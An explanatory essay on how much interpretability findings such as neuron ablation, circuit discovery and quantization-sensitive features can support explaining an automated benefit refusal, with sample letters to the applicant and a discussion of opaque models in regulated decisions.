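Claims about a model's internals need stricter comparisons. Researchers often switch off a group of neurons they think is important, then compare the effect with that of switching off a random group of the same size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this can mislead. A small model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its margin between the options by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. Yet the selected neurons apparently carried nothing about any particular city, even though these results made them look like the model's knowledge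 of capitals. Their values were nearly the same on every question, and replacing them with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the margin. An investigator who thinks certain neurons carry the applicant's postcode should therefore also try replacing their values with those from other applicants' forms.

A test that changes nothing is also weak evidence because the rest of the model may compensate for the damaged part. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied this with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, find the right name. In a model with 410 million parameters, deliberately crude 4-bit rounding of ten such heads reduced their direct contribution to the answer by 1.70 logits, but the model's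 margin fell by only 0.54. Larger models compensated less. After damage of 0.5 logits, the same model recovered completely, while one with 12 billion parameters still had a loss of 0.38. So if suppressing a "fraud" feature leaves the applicant's label unchanged, the feature may still have contributed to it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. More than one circuit may account for a refusal. In small networks trained on toy tasks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

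Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same in GPT-2, using the Mary-and-John sentences. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with all other connections switched off. They conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid account among many and should not be called *the* mechanism.

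But their search deliberately looked for circuits with little in common, and a circuit that can do a task alone isn't necessarily the part the model relies on when all of it is running. Yavuz's second experiment is closer to explaining a single answer, because the rest of the model keeps working. It used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that a model can answer with "Scar" only after identifying Simba. When Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba" into the harder one, the models answered "Simba" to that question too. One model needed only four of the 12.

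Yavuz tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons for each question. Across three small models, all 12 together could reverse the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two groups with no neuron in common could each reverse it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz picked that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

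Close cases may be the least likely to have a single internal explanation. Two experts could examine the same refusal, name different features, and both be right that suppressing theirs reverses the label. Each can report what the suppression did, but neither can say that their features are *the* reason. Tests on the form itself don't have this problem, because there is only one answer to what the serving model outputs when the savings are €9,900.

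*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far experts might disagree if a company used circuits in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The study again used GPT-2 and sentences of the Mary-and-John type. Mahale varied seven choices that any analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a component and how to score a circuit, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises. Of the combinations of these choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. When the scoring method was kept the same, statements still disagreed 59.4% of the time.

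The headline figure probably overstates how much careful experts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. But among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs still disagreed. Nobody knows yet whether larger models or other tasks would give similar figures.

Makou, Niu and colleagues got a more reassuring result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the words were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits looked different but were interchangeable, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough to reproduce at least 99% of their performance. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable, since whether one got a sentence right barely predicted whether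 another would. The most likely reason for the difference is that Makou and colleagues kept one method and changed its inputs, while Mahale changed the method. An expert who examines a refusal should therefore fix the method beforehand, run it several times and keep only what recurs, as Makou and colleagues advise.

Varying the method is still worthwhile because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the expert. Mahale proposes that anyone filing such a statement should list the defensible settings, run them all and report what share of them give the most common statement. If the regulator tolerates disagreement of α, that share must be at least 1 − α. With a tolerance of 20%, the GPT-2 statement would need 80%, but it reached 41%. If 30 of 50 analyses of the applicant's refusal traced her postcode's effect to a residence check, the share would be 60%, and the authority could offer that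 explanation only as a hypothesis. The same caution applies to feature attribution, where methods often disagree about a single case.

### Repeating the test on the serving model

Numerical noise limits how small an effect anyone can detect. When Yavuz repeated interventions with a different batch size and without cached values, the largest change in the margin was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Yavuz then ignored interactions between neurons that were smaller than three times this noise. The authority can apply the same rule. If a new postcode shifts the applicant's margin by 0.2 logits, but the margin of her unedited form varies by 0.3 between batches, the test has not detected an effect of the postcode.

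Quantization is a bigger concern, because experts often develop their tools on the full-precision model. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether internal features survive quantization. Duan used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into recognisable features much as a transcoder does. Duan applied the same autoencoder, without retraining it, to the original and quantized models' activations on the same text, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

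| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text slightly better than the original, so an ordinary quality check would not have shown that nearly a fifth of its features had changed. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were blurred rather than lost, and features that never became very active were the most likely to fail. Both models are small, and Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, which commercial methods improve on. Duan also didn't test whether a blurred feature still has the same effect on the output. Even so, an expert who found a "residence" feature in the 16-bit model would need to find it again in a 4-bit serving model before mentioning it.

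Explanations based on inputs can change as well, and how much depends on the model. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared LIME's explanations of five image classifiers before and after quantization. At 8 bits, the correlation was 0.987 for DenseNet161 but only 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0, even though EfficientNet-B0's accuracy remained competitive. LIME relies on random samples, so anyone repeating this comparison should first run LIME twice on the same copy of a model to see how much the explanations differ when the model hasn't changed.

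Language models' ability to recall facts seems less fragile under quantization. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits. Accuracy fell only modestly, although fewer neurons strongly supported the right answer after quantization. In one model, most of the loss of these neurons was in the last two layers.

Explanations that models write themselves can also become much less faithful in particular cases, even when the average loss is small. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, quantized six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that faithfulness fell by at most 3.9% on average. But with one 4-bit method, the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed a hint test fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, while two other 4-bit methods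 left it above 90%. A second test, which checks whether the inputs that influenced the answer also influenced the explanation, scored the damaged version higher than the original, so an authority that ran only that test would have missed the problem. The study also asked 48 people to rate explanations, and they found those from unquantized models more trustworthy and coherent. This is useful when writing to applicants, but it doesn't show that the explanations were true.

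The safest approach is to repeat the decisive tests on the serving model in its own numerical configuration. If the authority used several configurations and can't tell which one handled the form, it can use a procedure Zhang and Chu propose for fairness audits. The auditor lists the acceptable configurations and the tests before scoring anything, then reports the range of results across all the configurations. "The label changed at €9,900 in all three configurations" is a much stronger statement than the result of one run.

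### A reply when the run can be repeated

If the savings explanation passes these tests, the authority could write to the applicant as follows.

> On 3 March our software labelled your claim "not eligible", and an official opened your file and confirmed the refusal. We kept your form, the rules the software used and the version of the model. Your form gives your savings as €11,200, and the limit is €10,000. The software always picks the label with the higher score, so chance played no part. We ran your form again on the same system and got the same label. When we changed only your savings, to €9,900, the label changed to "eligible". We also tried 20 other postcodes in our area. The label stayed "not eligible" each time, but most of the postcodes moved the score slightly in your favour. We don't know why your postcode affected the score. The software may have been checking the residence rule,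 or it may have learned a link between your district and failed claims. An expert examined the model and could not tell which. If the savings figure is wrong, you can send us a bank statement by 30 April, and an official will decide your claim again. You can also appeal.

The letter gives facts from the records first, then test results, then hypotheses about the model's internals. The second paragraph reports what the authority changed and what happened, without using the word "because". Her lawyer or a court-appointed expert can repeat these tests, so the authority should attach the exact edits, the margins, the numerical configuration and the number of runs. If the expert used several methods, the attachment should give the share that agreed.

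The letter should mention the postcode even though it didn't change the result, because the applicant can't challenge an influence that nobody tells her about, and the same small effect may have decided someone else's claim. If the postcode alone had reversed her label, this letter would not be good enough. The authority would have to tell her that the postcode had decided the result, and it couldn't defend the refusal with an unproven theory about the residence rule. A person would need to decide the claim again.

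If the authority samples its labels, the second paragraph should instead give the odds of a refusal with her real savings and with lower savings.

### A reply when it cannot

Suppose instead that the supplier has withdrawn the model and nobody saved the retrieved rules. An honest letter is then shorter.

> On 3 March our software labelled your claim "not eligible", and an official confirmed the refusal. We still have your form and the label. We did not keep the rules the software retrieved that day, and our supplier has withdrawn the model, so we cannot find out which facts led to the label or whether different facts would have changed it. Our current software might give a different result for your form, so we have not used it to guess the reason. An official who has not seen the label will decide your claim again by 30 April, without the software, and will give you written reasons. If you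 are entitled to the benefit, we will pay it from the date of your first claim. You can still appeal against the original refusal.

The new official shouldn't see the label, because a person who knows the earlier result may look for reasons to agree with it. A fresh decision gives the applicant reasons she can check against her file, which is probably what she wanted most. She won't learn from it whether the first decision discriminated against her, and she may be left without the evidence to prove that it did.

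This remedy also creates a bad incentive. If a fresh decision always settles the matter, a careless operator can save money by not keeping records and redo only the few cases that people complain about. The other refusals then stand unexplained. A regulator should treat the missing record as a failure in itself and ask how many other refusals the authority can't reconstruct.

### Whether to use an opaque model at all

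The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can interpret from the start. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites her for the point that methods such as LIME and SHAP can misrepresent the model they are meant to explain. If the model is a short list of rules, an official can read the reason for a decision directly from it, without a separate explanation that might be wrong.

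Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers should have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones. They take seriously the usual objection to requiring transparency, which is that complex models predict better, so giving them up would lead to more wrong decisions. But they also cite a Canadian report which argues that complex models aren't always more accurate, since accuracy depends on the task.

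Others answer that a person affected by a decision mainly needs reasons she can contest. Courts review officials' decisions on the stated reasons and the file, without knowing what the official was thinking. On this view, it is enough to test the software's behaviour, allow appeals and have a human being give reasons. But an official who confirms every label the software assigns and then finds a reason in the file is justifying the refusal without giving the actual reason for it. These safeguards are enough only if officials make the decisions themselves, which the authority can check by counting how often they overrule the software.

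Rudin's argument is the stronger one for most of this applicant's claim. Comparing savings with a limit takes one line of ordinary code. A language model might help to read letters and scanned bank statements, but the applicant could correct the savings figure it extracts, and the code could then make the comparison. Her argument is harder to apply to a task such as finding a tumour on a scan, where nobody can write down adequate rules.

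Financial supervisors have mostly settled between the two positions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body for insurance supervisors lets insurers make the use of tools such as Shapley values or LIME a condition of using complex systems, provided that they recognise the tools' limits. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, insurers could consider a simpler model. If a highly complex system can't reach the desired level of explainability, they should consider other measures such as guardrails and human oversight. Supervisors differ most over models that a firm rents. American guidance accepts that a bank may have to rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the model with others, and Japan's accepts the best available information. The United Arab Emirates treats a model that the firm doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

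Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would go further and allow waivers for models that miss the explainability standard but clearly outperform simpler ones. Only models that fall short by a limited amount would qualify, and the firm would need safeguards such as frequent repeatability tests, monitoring, human oversight and automatic shut-offs for extreme situations. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest restricting the types of risk covered or setting a stricter minimum for the calculated amount. These are proposals, not rules. Repeatability tests are sensible, but a model can pass them while relying on the same bad reason each time, so supervisors should also ask for tests with changed inputs.

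Singapore's data protection commission and media regulator warned in 2020 guidance, which the paper cites, that a technical explanation may not help an ordinary consumer. A statement such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" may be more useful. The EU Court of Justice has since suggested the same kind of answer. A European bank would have to give one even if a banking supervisor granted it a waiver, because the customer's right comes from data protection law.
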